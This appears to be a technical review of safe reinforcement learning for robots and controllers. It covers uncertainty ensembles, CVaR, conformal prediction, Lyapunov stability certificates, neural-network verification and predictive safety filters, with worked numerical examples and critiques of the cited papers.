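However, the networks may not disagree about unfamiliar inputs. They have the same structure and are trained on largely the same data, so they may all make the same mistake. Lütjens and colleagues extended the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017). Kahn and colleagues warn that robots usually have time to run only a few networks, which often makes the uncertainty estimate inaccurate, and that dropout underestimates uncertainty.

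Researchers still use such groups of networks, or *ensembles*. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a safety filter to keep the system in states where the ensemble's uncertainty is low enough. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026) uses an ensemble for a laboratory robot that learns from expert demonstrations, and presents the link between disagreement among the networks and error as a hypothesis.

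### Four sensor faults and an uncooperative pedestrian

The main experiments used a simulator with one robot and one pedestrian. In training, the pedestrian cooperated by also steering to avoid a collision. Lütjens and colleagues then interfered with the robot's observations and compared the robot with a baseline trained without the variance penalty.

| Observations | Uncertainty | Collisions compared with baseline |
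|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | Similar |
| Noise added to position and velocity | 0.820 | Fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| 20% of observations dropped | 1.93 | Similar |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

Each uncertainty figure is the sum of the variances of all 11 motions, so it cannot exceed 11 · 0.25 = 2.75. With the position hidden, the average variance per motion was 0.22, so most estimates were close to either 0 or 1, in two groups of similar size.

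High uncertainty does not help the robot choose if it is the same for every motion, because the variance penalty then cancels out. This may be why the robot had no fewer collisions than the baseline when observations were dropped, although the baseline took longer to reach the goal in that test. It cannot be the whole explanation, because hiding the position raised total uncertainty further and the penalty still helped.

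All four tests simulate sensor problems, but the work is motivated by the danger of unfamiliar pedestrian behaviour. The opening illustration shows an uncooperative pedestrian on a personal vehicle, and the abstract describes a policy that "cautiously avoids pedestrians that exhibit unseen behavior". When Lütjens and colleagues tested an agent trained with cooperative pedestrians on uncooperative ones, the uncertainty did not rise significantly. They report this in their discussion, without collision figures. Tambon and colleagues omit this result from their summary, which repeats the claim that the model knows what it does not know.

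Lütjens and colleagues suggest two explanations. Dropout may underestimate uncertainty, or the uncooperative pedestrians may not have looked new, since cooperative ones also walk in a straight line while they are far away.

If the second explanation is right, better uncertainty estimates would not solve the problem. Suppose that 95% of training encounters with a pedestrian walking straight towards the robot from 10 m away ended without a collision because the pedestrian stepped aside. Every network then learns to predict a risk of about 5%, and the variance is close to zero. For a pedestrian who never steps aside, the true risk is much higher, but the networks still predict about 5%. An ensemble can detect unfamiliar inputs, but this input is familiar and only its consequences have changed. The pedestrian's behaviour starts to look unusual only at close range, when it may be too late for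 the robot to get out of the way.

### Learning from gentle crashes

The pedestrian method does not make training safe. To encourage exploration, the weight λ_v starts at −50,000 and rises gradually to 200, so at first the robot seeks out motions that it is unsure about. A variance of 0.02 initially earns it 1,000 points, 40 times the penalty for a collision that is certain to happen. In one test with a static obstacle near the starting point, a robot with a constant weight got stuck with a policy that collided in 80% of runs, whereas the changing weight led to a better policy.

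Kahn and colleagues wanted a robot that could learn on real hardware without wrecking it. Their networks predict collisions from camera images and a planned sequence of controls. The penalty for a collision grows with the square of the speed, so a crash at 1.6 m/s is penalised four times as heavily as one at 0.8 m/s. An unsure robot therefore slows down, and its early crashes are gentle.

To account for uncertainty, they use a pessimistic collision probability,

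P = L(m + λs), where L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)).

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the networks' raw outputs, which L converts to values between 0 and 1. With m = −3 and s = 2, the probability is 5% for λ = 0, 27% for λ = 1 and 73% for λ = 2.

Kahn and colleagues measure the spread before this conversion because L shrinks differences between outputs when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. If five networks produce raw outputs of −8, −7, −6, −5 and −4, the corresponding probabilities are all below 2% and their variance is about 0.00004. Lütjens and colleagues calculate the variance of the probabilities, so this disagreement would add less than 0.01 to the cost in their formula. Their method is therefore least sensitive to disagreement when the networks all predict that a motion is safe.

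The uncertainty term might have helped simply by making the robot slower everywhere. Kahn and colleagues tested this in simulation by replacing the uncertainty with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not make training safer. A constant of 100 did, but the simulated quadrotor flew much more slowly than intended. The real uncertainty estimate made crashes gentler with a smaller loss of performance, so it did contain information about the surroundings.

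They then trained a real quadrotor to fly around a single obstacle at 1.6 m/s. A human pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the program counted each takeover as a collision. Over five experiments with each setting, the uncertainty-aware quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions, especially at high speed, but took longer to approach its target speed. They also trained a one-tenth-scale car, which was allowed to crash at full speed. The uncertainty-aware car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than one that ignored uncertainty, but there were only two experiments per setting. With or without the uncertainty term, the car's final policy avoided collisions in almost 70% of runs.

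The later pedestrian method leaves out speed because, as Lütjens and colleagues point out, slowing down is not always safe, for example when a car is on a motorway.

### When the outcome itself is uncertain

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) handles outcome uncertainty, such as what another driver will do next, by predicting both the average and the spread of the return. It then trains the policy to maximise the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Tetteh and Fleming's tail test in the first section applies the same idea to costs.

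If the returns follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

CVaR_α = μ − σ · φ(z)/α,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and z is the point with a share α of the curve to its left. For α = 5%, z is −1.645, φ(z) is 0.103 and the ratio is 2.06. A policy with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 has a CVaR of about 1.7. One with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 has a CVaR of about 5.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning prefers the first policy, and an agent that maximises CVaR at 5% prefers the second. (The formula as Tang and colleagues print it has α in place of z. Taken literally, it would give 6.9 and 7.2, and much less caution.)

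A single network learns policies for all values of α. Each training episode uses a random α between 0.01 and 1, which the network receives as an input, so an engineer can adjust the level of caution after training.

A normal distribution fits the returns poorly when a few runs end in a crash. In Tang and colleagues' driving simulator, a collision scores −50 points, and a manoeuvre completed in 50 steps scores about 28. If 2% of runs end in a collision and the rest take 50 steps, the mean is 26.8, the standard deviation is 11 and the formula gives a 5% CVaR of about 4. But the worst 5% of runs include all the collisions, which make up 2% of runs, and another 3% that score about 28, so their actual average is about −3. Tang and colleagues suggest distributions with heavier tails or several peaks for future work.

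They trained the car on an unprotected left turn and on a motorway merge, then made the traffic faster and denser. With α at 0.02, 0.1 or 0.3, the car completed every left turn without a collision. Merging was harder. The table gives the range over six altered traffic conditions, with 100 runs in each. DDPG and PPO maximise the average return.

| Policy | Collisions when merging | Successful merges |
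|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| α = 0.3 | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| α = 0.6 | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| α = 1 | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG | 1–5% | 95–99% |
| PPO | 24–40% | 59–76% |

Tang and colleagues write that their cautious policies kept the success rate high, which is true of the left turn. But at α = 0.02 the car almost never merged, although it had merged in every run under the training conditions. It avoided collisions mostly by not completing the manoeuvre. With 100 runs per condition, even zero observed collisions is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

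Predicting the spread of outcomes does not replace an ensemble. Kahn and colleagues explain that a network trained to output a variance learns the noise in its data and may still give a low variance for an unfamiliar input. Lütjens and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches so that a policy would be cautious about both unfamiliar situations and familiar risks.

### Predicting failures in order to test

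An engineer can also use a learned predictor to choose test cases, where its errors do less harm. The predictor that Uesato and colleagues trained on weaker versions of the agent (see the first section) can also speed up estimates of how often the finished agent fails.

Testing difficult starts more often would otherwise exaggerate the failure rate, so the method gives those tests less weight. Suppose an awkward starting position makes up 1% of normal starts but 50% of the tests. Each failure from that position counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. If the predictor is wrong, testing becomes less efficient, but the estimate remains correct on average as long as every start that can fail has some chance of being selected. With few tests, the estimate can easily be too low if the predictor underestimates the risk of some starts.

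With the predictor, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 simulated episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. In simulated driving, they needed 750 instead of 11,000. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, random testing found no failures in 36 of them and so could not rank those 36. The predictor helped them select a version that was over three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing.

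The method assumes that the final agent's failures are related to those of weaker agents. If training removes the old weaknesses and introduces a different one, the predictor may choose the wrong cases to test.

### Regions with a stated coverage

An ensemble variance of, say, 0.02 does not correspond to a fixed rate of wrong predictions or accidents, so the weight of 200 is a matter of judgement. The probabilities from a *calibrated* predictor match how often events happen. For example, 10% of the motions that it gives a 10% risk of collision end in one.

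*Conformal prediction* offers a related guarantee for any predictor, good or bad, by measuring its errors on fresh data. Suppose an engineer predicts where each of 99 pedestrians will be one second later and ranks the errors from smallest to largest. The 90th is 0.4 m, so she draws a circle of radius 0.4 m around the next pedestrian's predicted position. If this pedestrian comes from the same population, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest and the pedestrian is inside the circle.

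This argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the 100 pedestrians makes no difference to the probabilities. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) calls this the core assumption. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses conformal prediction to monitor a learned controller, and overrides it if the worst case within the predicted region would break a rule. It presents the basic guarantee as free of assumptions about the data's distribution. The guarantee does allow the errors to have a distribution of any shape, but it still requires exchangeability.

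Even when the assumption holds, 90% is an average over pedestrians. If one in twenty pedestrians runs, the circles could miss every runner and still reach 90% overall by covering about 95% of the walkers. The figure also applies to each prediction separately. For a 95% chance that all 50 predictions in a run are correct, the engineer would need 99.9% coverage for each one, unless she knows how the errors are related.

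### When the crowd changes

Reinforcement learning easily breaks exchangeability because pedestrians react to the robot, and a new policy may provoke different reactions from those in the calibration data. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists other causes, including changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms, and concludes that old calibration data cannot simply be reused.

Coverage can fall by as much as the *total variation distance* between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If nominal coverage is 90%, guaranteed coverage drops to 70% at a distance of 0.2 and to zero at 0.9. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies such a bound to the states in which a robot's policy makes errors. Only a shift in those states matters, so a change such as starting farther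 from the obstacles may not reduce coverage.

An engineer who knows the size of the shift can enlarge the regions to compensate. Engineers seldom make such corrections in practice because, according to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the necessary quantities are hard to evaluate, particularly with high-dimensional data.

*Adaptive conformal inference* avoids the problem by adjusting the circles as the robot drives. After each prediction, the program updates the radius r:

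new r = old r + γ(miss − α),

where miss is 1 if the pedestrian ended up outside the circle and 0 otherwise, α is the target share of misses and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1 m, a miss enlarges the radius by 9 cm and a hit shrinks it by 1 cm. These changes balance when one prediction in ten misses. Adding up all the updates over T predictions gives

share of misses = α + (final r − initial r)/(γT).

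As long as the radius stays within bounds, the last term shrinks towards zero, so the share of misses approaches α even if the crowd keeps changing.

This guarantee holds over the long run, not for the next pedestrian. If the crowd speeds up and the typical error jumps from 0.4 m to 1.3 m, the circle grows large enough only after ten misses, and in each miss someone was outside the predicted region. The program also can't detect an error until the predicted moment arrives.

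*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines adaptive circles with reinforcement learning. The method runs several versions of the radius update with different step sizes and favours those that have recently worked best. The policy receives the radii as inputs. Its training limits the robot's average intrusion into the circles, as in a constrained Markov decision process, so the conformal guarantee covers the predictions but does not rule out collisions.

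In the simulation, a robot crosses a 12 m square with 20 people in it. Under the training conditions, the robot collided in 2.93% of runs with both the radii and the budget, 5.92% with only the radii, and 7.33% with neither. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding the budget, which determines how the robot responds to the uncertainty.

Yao and colleagues then doubled the maximum speed of a fifth of the people to 2 m/s. The collision rate of the full method rose to 12.75%, more than four times its previous level, while the other two versions reached 25.81% and 23.04%. When people walked in tight groups, the full method collided in 5.71% of runs and the others in 28.93% and 16.88%. Because of the added caution, the robot took about 17.5 seconds to reach its goal under the training conditions instead of 12.9.

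Yao and colleagues also ran the policy on a real wheeled robot among pedestrians outdoors, without further training, but their collision rates all come from simulation. They acknowledge that their method reduces the effect of unfamiliar conditions without eliminating it, and that nobody can test every way a crowd might change.

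## Proving that a learned controller is stable: from a pendulum to neural networks

Engineers have fairly good equations for how a pendulum, a chemical reactor or a drone behaves. With these equations, they can prove that a controller brings the system to its target from every starting state in some region, including untested ones. The method is over a century old and also works for neural network controllers, although checking them takes much more computation.

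### A quantity that falls at every step

Let x be a machine's distance from its target. Left alone, the machine drifts away, and x grows by 20% per step. The controller can add an input u:

next x = 1.2x + u.

If the controller always applies u = −0.5x, the next distance is 0.7x. A machine that starts at x = 1 moves to 0.7, 0.49, 0.343 and so on towards zero.

For most machines, nobody can calculate whole runs this easily. Aleksandr Lyapunov's method, published in 1892, only requires looking at one step. The engineer needs a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. Such a *Lyapunov function* is often the machine's energy or something similar. In the example, V = x² works because each step changes it to (0.7x)², which is 49% of its previous value, so both V and x shrink towards zero.

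Real machines have limited inputs. Suppose u must stay between −1 and 1, so that beyond x = 2 the controller can only apply −1. From x = 4, the machine still gets closer to its target, since 1.2 · 4 − 1 = 3.8, but from x = 6 it moves away to 6.2 and never comes back. The boundary is at 5, so the *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the machine reaches its target, is |x| < 5.

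To certify part of this region, engineers usually choose a *level set*, which contains every state where V is at most some number c. If V falls from every state in the set except the target, no run can leave the set, because V would have to rise above c. With c = 16, for example, the level set is |x| ≤ 4.

Now suppose an unknown push d of up to 0.05 in either direction disturbs every step, so next x = 0.7x + d. In the worst case, the next distance is 0.7|x| + 0.05. This is smaller than |x| only if |x| is above 0.05/0.3, or about 0.167. At x = 0.1, a push can move the machine out to 0.12.

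The proof therefore shows only that the machine approaches the band within 0.167 of the target and stays there once inside. A better proof could not make the band smaller, because a constant push of 0.05 holds this machine at 0.167.

### When part of the model is unknown

So far the engineer has known the figures 1.2 and 0.05. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) instead start with a rough model and learn its errors from data. They want to improve the policy as the data comes in, without the system ever leaving the region of attraction.

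They represent the errors with a *Gaussian process*, the curve-fitting method with error margins that Cheng and colleagues use in their safety layer. A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as a random choice from a family of curves. A formula called the kernel specifies how closely the function's values at two points are related, based on the distance between the points.

A common kernel is k = e^(−r²/2), where r is the distance between two points. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 everywhere before any measurements. One exact measurement reduces it to √(1 − k²), which is 0.47 at a distance of 0.5 from the measured point, 0.80 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3. This kernel therefore guarantees high uncertainty far from the data, whereas the networks in an ensemble may agree there.

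Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the true next state lies within β standard deviations of the estimate. They then calculate the highest value V could take after the next step and require it to be below V's current value.

### From a grid to every state

A computer cannot check this condition at infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues check it on a grid and use *Lipschitz constants* to cover the states in between. A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how steep a function can be. If the constant is 2, moving the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.02.

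In the example with u = −0.5x and |x| ≤ 1, the constants are 2 for V = x², 1.2 for the dynamics and 0.5 for the controller. Berkenkamp and colleagues combine them into

L = 2 · 1.2 · (0.5 + 1) + 2 = 5.6.

If V falls by more than 5.6τ at a grid point, it must also fall at every state within τ of that point. With 1,000 evenly spaced points, τ is 0.001, so V must fall by more than 0.0056 to pass the test. It falls by 0.51x², so the test succeeds for |x| above 0.105.

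Model uncertainty makes the test harder to pass. If the predicted next state may be wrong by up to 0.05, V may be higher than predicted by up to 2 · 0.05 = 0.1. The test then succeeds only for |x| above 0.455, compared with 0.167 in the direct calculation for a push of the same size. If more data reduces the possible error to 0.005, the limit drops to 0.175.

The test always fails close to the target, where V is already too small to fall by a fixed amount. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore assume that they start with a controller known to stabilise the machine in a small region around the target.

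### How the certified region grows

The algorithm repeats four steps. It adjusts the policy to reduce long-term cost, with a penalty where V might not fall. It then finds the largest level set in which every grid point passes the test. Within that set, it tries an action whose outcome is especially uncertain. Finally, it adds the result to the Gaussian process.

The action it tries may differ a lot from the policy's. Suppose the certified region is |x| ≤ 1 and the machine is at x = 0.5, where the policy would choose u = −0.25. If predictions are accurate to within 0.05, any action from −1.55 to 0.35 keeps the next state inside the region. The certified policy can then take over and bring the machine back, so it serves as the backup controller while it is being improved.

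Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their algorithm explores nearly as far as one that already knows, to within a small error, the effect of every action in the safe set. The version they ran keeps the safety argument but lacks the exploration guarantee, because the idealised policy update is intractable.

The test system was a simulated pendulum that has to balance upright. Its motor is weak, so beyond a certain angle the pendulum always falls. The rough model used to design the initial controller had too low a mass and no friction, so that controller pushed too gently and worked only near the top. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The policy performed much better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during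 learning.

For V they used the policy's expected future cost, which reinforcement learning estimates anyway. Without discounting, if every state except the target has a positive cost, V falls at each step because the cost just incurred is no longer in the future. With a discount factor γ, V falls only where the immediate cost is more than (1 − γ)V, which is 1% of V at γ = 0.99. V is therefore only a candidate, and the grid test determines where it works.

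### What has to be true beforehand

The guarantee requires correct Lipschitz constants. If the true dynamics are steeper than assumed, V can rise between two grid points that both pass the check. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that in a system with sudden jumps, a slight change of policy can completely change the behaviour. The loss of grip when a tyre crosses from dry road onto ice is close to such a jump.

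The kernel must also suit the machine. If the model error varies faster than the kernel allows, the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates will be too small between measurements. The proof requires a known bound on the size and roughness of this error, which an engineer cannot determine from the data alone. It also requires the machine to be deterministic, with noise only in the measurements.

In theory, the multiplier β depends on this bound, the measurement noise and the amount of data. Berkenkamp and colleagues found that this made the intervals too wide for efficient learning, so they set β to 2 in the experiment. They acknowledge that the guarantee then applies to each state separately, not jointly to all of them, which is the same gap as in Cheng and colleagues' layer. The pendulum experiment therefore shows that the method works in one simulation, but without the theorem's full guarantee.

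### Why the grid becomes too large

Berkenkamp and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest grid point by adding up the differences along all axes. Suppose each state variable ranges from −1 to 1 and τ is 0.01. A single variable then needs 100 cells. With two variables, the corners of a cell of the same width are twice as far from its centre, so each axis needs 200 cells. In general, *n* variables need (100n)^n cells.

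That makes 40,000 cells for a pendulum, which has two variables, angle and speed. A cart balancing a pole has four variables and needs 26 billion cells. A drone moving in a vertical plane has six and needs 4.7 · 10¹⁶. At a million cells per second, checking them takes 0.04 seconds, seven hours and about 1,500 years, respectively. The check can run offline, because a certified policy stays certified, but 1,500 years is still too long. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a finer grid only where necessary, as the neural-network verifiers described below do.

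### A network with a built-in limit

The other stability result in the 2021 review, by Nguyen and colleagues, avoids the grid by using a type of network introduced in *NAIS-NET* (Ciccone, Gallieri and colleagues, 2018). Each layer receives the original input again and adds a correction to the previous layer's output. These corrections shrink from layer to layer, so the output converges as the network gets deeper.

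*Towards Neural Network Based Control with Guarantees*, a companion paper by Zieger, Matschek and colleagues, outlines the proof. An infinitely deep network of this type would be a linear controller, such as u = −0.5x, whose stability near the target is easy to check. A network with finitely many layers deviates from this limit, and the proof determines how much deviation the system can tolerate. If the deviation starts at 10 and each layer reduces it by 10%, 35 layers are enough to bring it below a tolerance of 0.2722.

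Zieger and colleagues calculated the tolerance of 0.2722 for a simulated chemical reactor, for which their network needed at least 243 layers of 20 neurons each. The controller adjusts the coolant flow to keep a concentration and a temperature at values where the reactor is unstable on its own. The network achieved this in simulation, but the guarantee requires it to stay close to a linear controller, so it loses much of the flexibility that makes neural networks attractive.

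The guarantee is *nominal*, meaning it assumes the model matches the reactor exactly. Zieger and colleagues also estimated one of its constants from sampled states and added the limits on coolant flow afterwards. Their network learned by imitating a model predictive controller, so this example involves no reinforcement learning, although the review lists the method under safe reinforcement learning.

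### Learning the Lyapunov function too

Finding V by hand is difficult for complicated machines. Instead, a second neural network can represent V and be trained together with the controller. This network may satisfy the stability conditions at millions of sampled states and still violate them at states in between, so a separate program has to check the two networks together after training.

Chang, Roohi and Gao introduced one such method in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). An *SMT solver*, a general-purpose program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas, searches for a state where the Lyapunov conditions fail. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data and the search starts again. If it shows that no such state exists, this proves that the networks satisfy the conditions.

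Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) report in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* that this method had difficulty with more than two state variables. A later method by other researchers handled four. It also seemed to work for a simplified aircraft with six, but Yang and colleagues discovered that its program had skipped parts of the region. The verification failed after the program was corrected, which shows that a formal proof can be unreliable if the program that checks it has an error.

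Yang and colleagues use a search that needs less compute during training. It follows the slope of the functions towards states where the conditions fail, and it finds many of these states quickly, though it can miss some. They run the compute-intensive verification only after training. They also design V to be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so the verifier only has to check that V falls and that the next state stays inside the region under study.

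Yang and colleagues also require V to fall only in the region they want to certify, which may extend to the sides of a box around the target. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box and then certified the largest level set that fitted inside it.

In the paper's example, every step multiplies the state by 0.9, V is the squared distance from the target, and the box is a square with sides of length 2. The earlier approach certifies a circle that covers 79% of the square, while the new one certifies the whole square. With six variables instead of two, the earlier approach certifies a ball that covers only 8% of the box.

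### Checking a whole box at once

Yang and colleagues use the verifier α,β-CROWN, which checks whole boxes of states instead of single points. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The verifier encloses every nonlinear function between two straight lines. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so for inputs z between −1 and 1, the output lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. The verifier carries these lines through all the layers to get guaranteed bounds on how much V changes anywhere in the box.

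If the bounds are too loose to decide, the program splits the box and tries again. The first example shows this with a simpler kind of bound. There, V falls by x² − 0.49x². For x between 0.5 and 1, the first term is at least 0.25 and the second at most 0.49, so V falls by at least −0.24, which doesn't prove that it falls at all. Splitting the box at 0.75 gives a bound of 0.07 for the upper half, which passes because it is positive, and −0.03 for the lower half. Splitting the lower half again gives 0.06 and 0.12. These three boxes are enough to prove that V falls everywhere between 0.5 and 1.

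Only the difficult parts need small boxes, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at a time. The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of variables. If the program runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

The area near the target is a problem here too. With the simple bounds above, a box from a to b passes only if a is more than 0.7b, so the boxes keep shrinking as they approach zero and never reach it. One solution is to leave out a small region around the target and prove that every run enters it and stays there. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) instead uses a separate calculation for this region, in the case of a magnetically levitated iron ball. Very close to the target, the system behaves almost linearly, and a standard test shows that it is stable there.

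The tutorial by Li and colleagues also covers disturbances of limited size. The verifier has to show that V shrinks by a fixed share at every step, apart from an amount that the disturbance can add. For the earlier example with pushes of up to 0.05, one such bound is

next V ≤ 0.7V + 0.0083.

The two effects balance at V = 0.028, or |x| = 0.167, the same neighbourhood as before. However, the verifier must check every combination of state and disturbance, so each independent disturbance adds another dimension to the search.

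### Are these still toy problems?

Yang and colleagues report the following verification times for networks trained with their method. All the systems are simulated.

| System | What the controller observes | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | Full state | 39 seconds |
| Drone in a vertical plane | Full state | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 94 seconds |
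| Drone in a vertical plane | Six lidar distances | 8.9 hours |

When the controller sees the full state, the drone has three times as many variables as the pendulum, but verification takes about 120 times as long. If the controller sees only part of the state, a third network estimates the rest, and the proof has to cover errors in that estimate. Including these errors brings the lidar example to eight dimensions, which Yang and colleagues call moderate.

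A pendulum can also be a difficult test if the motor is weak. In the version where the controller receives only the angle, Yang and colleagues limited the motor to a third of the maximum torque that gravity can exert. The earlier studies they compare with allowed more than eight times gravity's maximum torque, even though their controllers received the full state.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, focus on enlarging the certified region. They train a function that is close to 0 near the target, rises the longer the system takes to settle, and should reach 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction. The program can then pick training states from both inside and outside the region. Random sampling would rarely find states inside it. For a cart with a pole, for example, the final region filled less than 1% of the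 training space.

Their certified regions had between 5 and 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Volume grows quickly with dimension, so with six variables, a region only about 7.3 times as wide in every direction has 150,000 times the volume. Verification was 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, an SMT solver, but this comparison includes only the systems they verified.

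Their proofs also treat time as continuous, although a digital controller acts in steps. The difference can matter if the steps are long. Suppose the input sets the rate at which x changes, and the controller sets that rate to −3x per second. With continuous updates, x goes to zero. If the controller updates once a second and holds its output in between, the next value is x − 3x = −2x, so x changes sign and doubles in size at every step.

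Other recent work also tests its methods on small systems. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds a neural network to a simple quadratic V and checks the result with an SMT solver. Its levitated-ball example has three state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) limits how steep the network for V can be, which makes it easier to verify. Its method verified a pendulum in all trials, whereas dReal ran for over an hour without an answer in two of four trials. For a system with three variables, dReal timed out in three of four trials.

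The review's 2021 conclusion is therefore partly out of date. Verifiers can now handle general neural networks for systems with six to eight state variables, and the certified regions are much larger. But a drone that moves freely in three dimensions has twelve state variables, and Yang and colleagues leave control from camera images to future work. Training with the verifier's bounds in the objective can make verification faster. When Li and colleagues did this for the planar drone, the resulting network took a fifth of the time to verify, which is a useful gain but small compared with the time that several more state variables would add.

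The results are also less directly about reinforcement learning than the review's heading suggests. Yang and colleagues train their controllers to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions over a large region, not to collect reward. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2024) does start from agents trained by reinforcement learning, and it describes certificates for these agents as difficult to learn and even harder to verify.

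A proof about a simulated machine may not apply to the real one. *Data driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) considers a policy trained in simulation and then used to control a machine with unknown dynamics. No formal guarantee from the simulation carries over to the real machine, so the paper derives new stability conditions from measurements of that machine, including noisy ones.

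### A stable path through a hole in the floor

A stable controller can hit an obstacle by overshooting its target, like the car in the first section, but it can also run into danger while getting closer to the target at every step. Suppose a robot on a flat floor has to reach the point (0, 0), and each step multiplies both its coordinates by 0.7. The squared distance to the target falls by 51% per step, so the robot reaches the target from anywhere.

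Suppose there is a hole of radius 0.2 m centred on (2, 0). A robot that starts at (4, 0) moves to (2.8, 0) and then to (1.96, 0), where it falls in. V decreases from 16 to 7.84 to 3.84, as the proof requires. The proof does not account for the hole because the equations describe a floor without one.

A level set that excludes the hole still proves that every start less than 1.8 m from the target is safe. However, it excludes starting points such as (0, 4), from which the robot would travel straight to the target without going near the hole.

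Jin and colleagues avoid this restriction by training two functions together with the policy. A Lyapunov-like function ensures that the system reaches its goal, and a barrier function keeps it out of the failure set. But their training checks only sampled states, and it averages some values before applying a penalty. For example, the barrier function should be zero or negative at every starting state. If its values at three of them are −3, −3 and 1, the average is negative, so there is no penalty even though the third value breaks the condition.

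Yang and colleagues list this method among those without a formal guarantee. A verifier can check both functions after training. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, switching α,β-CROWN from a Lyapunov condition to another property usually takes only a few lines of code, but someone still has to specify where the hole is.

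## A method that belongs to all three classes: probabilistic predictive certification

The stability proofs in the previous section cover a whole region of states in advance, and the computation they need grows quickly with the number of variables. A *predictive safety filter* checks only the machine's current state. At every step, it looks for a short plan that starts with the learned controller's proposed action and ends somewhere safe, and it changes the action if there is no such plan. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) extends this idea to machines whose model is uncertain.

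### A plan that ends somewhere safe

Suppose first that the model is exact. The machine is in state x and the learned controller proposes the input u_L. The filter then chooses N inputs, u₀ to u_{N−1}, that

minimise |u_L − u₀| subject to

- x₀ = x,
- x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),
- x_i ∈ X and u_i ∈ U for i = 0, …, N − 1,
- x_N ∈ X_f.

Here f is the model, X is the set of allowed states and U is the set of available inputs. X_f is the *terminal set*, a set of allowed states in which a known, simple controller can keep the machine indefinitely. The machine carries out only u₀, and the filter then plans again. If a valid plan can start with the proposal, the minimum is zero and the proposal passes unchanged. The linear safety layer of Dalal and colleagues also makes the smallest correction, but it predicts only one step ahead.

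For example, a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a stop line 16 m away that it must not cross. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², and the filter plans five steps of half a second each. The terminal set contains the states in which the car is stopped at or before the line. The policy proposes keeping the car's speed constant for the first step, which takes it 5 m closer to the line. The car can then brake to a stop in the remaining four steps, travelling another 10 m. This plan ends 1 m before the line, so the filter accepts the proposal.

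Half a second later, the line is 11 m away and the policy again proposes to hold the car's speed. That would leave 6 m for a stop that takes 10 m, so no valid plan starts this way. The filter already has a valid plan: the four braking steps left over from the previous plan, followed by a fifth step of standing still. It can also search for a plan closer to the proposal. Braking at 4 m/s² in the first step is just enough, and the car then stops exactly on the line.

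The same argument works for any machine. Dropping the first step of a valid plan and adding one step of the terminal controller at the end gives a valid plan for the next state. A filter that starts with a valid plan therefore has one at every later step. This property is called *recursive feasibility*.

A short horizon makes the filter more restrictive. Every plan in the example must stop the car within four steps of the first action, and four steps of full braking remove 10 m/s. The filter would therefore limit the car to 10 m/s even on an empty road.

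### Tightening the constraints

A real machine does not follow its plan exactly. Wabersich and colleagues plan with a linear model, z_{i+1} = Az_i + Bv_i, where z is the planned state and v the planned input. The machine then carries out

u = v₀ + K(x − z₀),

where the matrix K is a feedback controller that pulls the true state x back towards the planned state. The deviation e = x − z changes according to

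next e = (A + BK)e + model error + noise.

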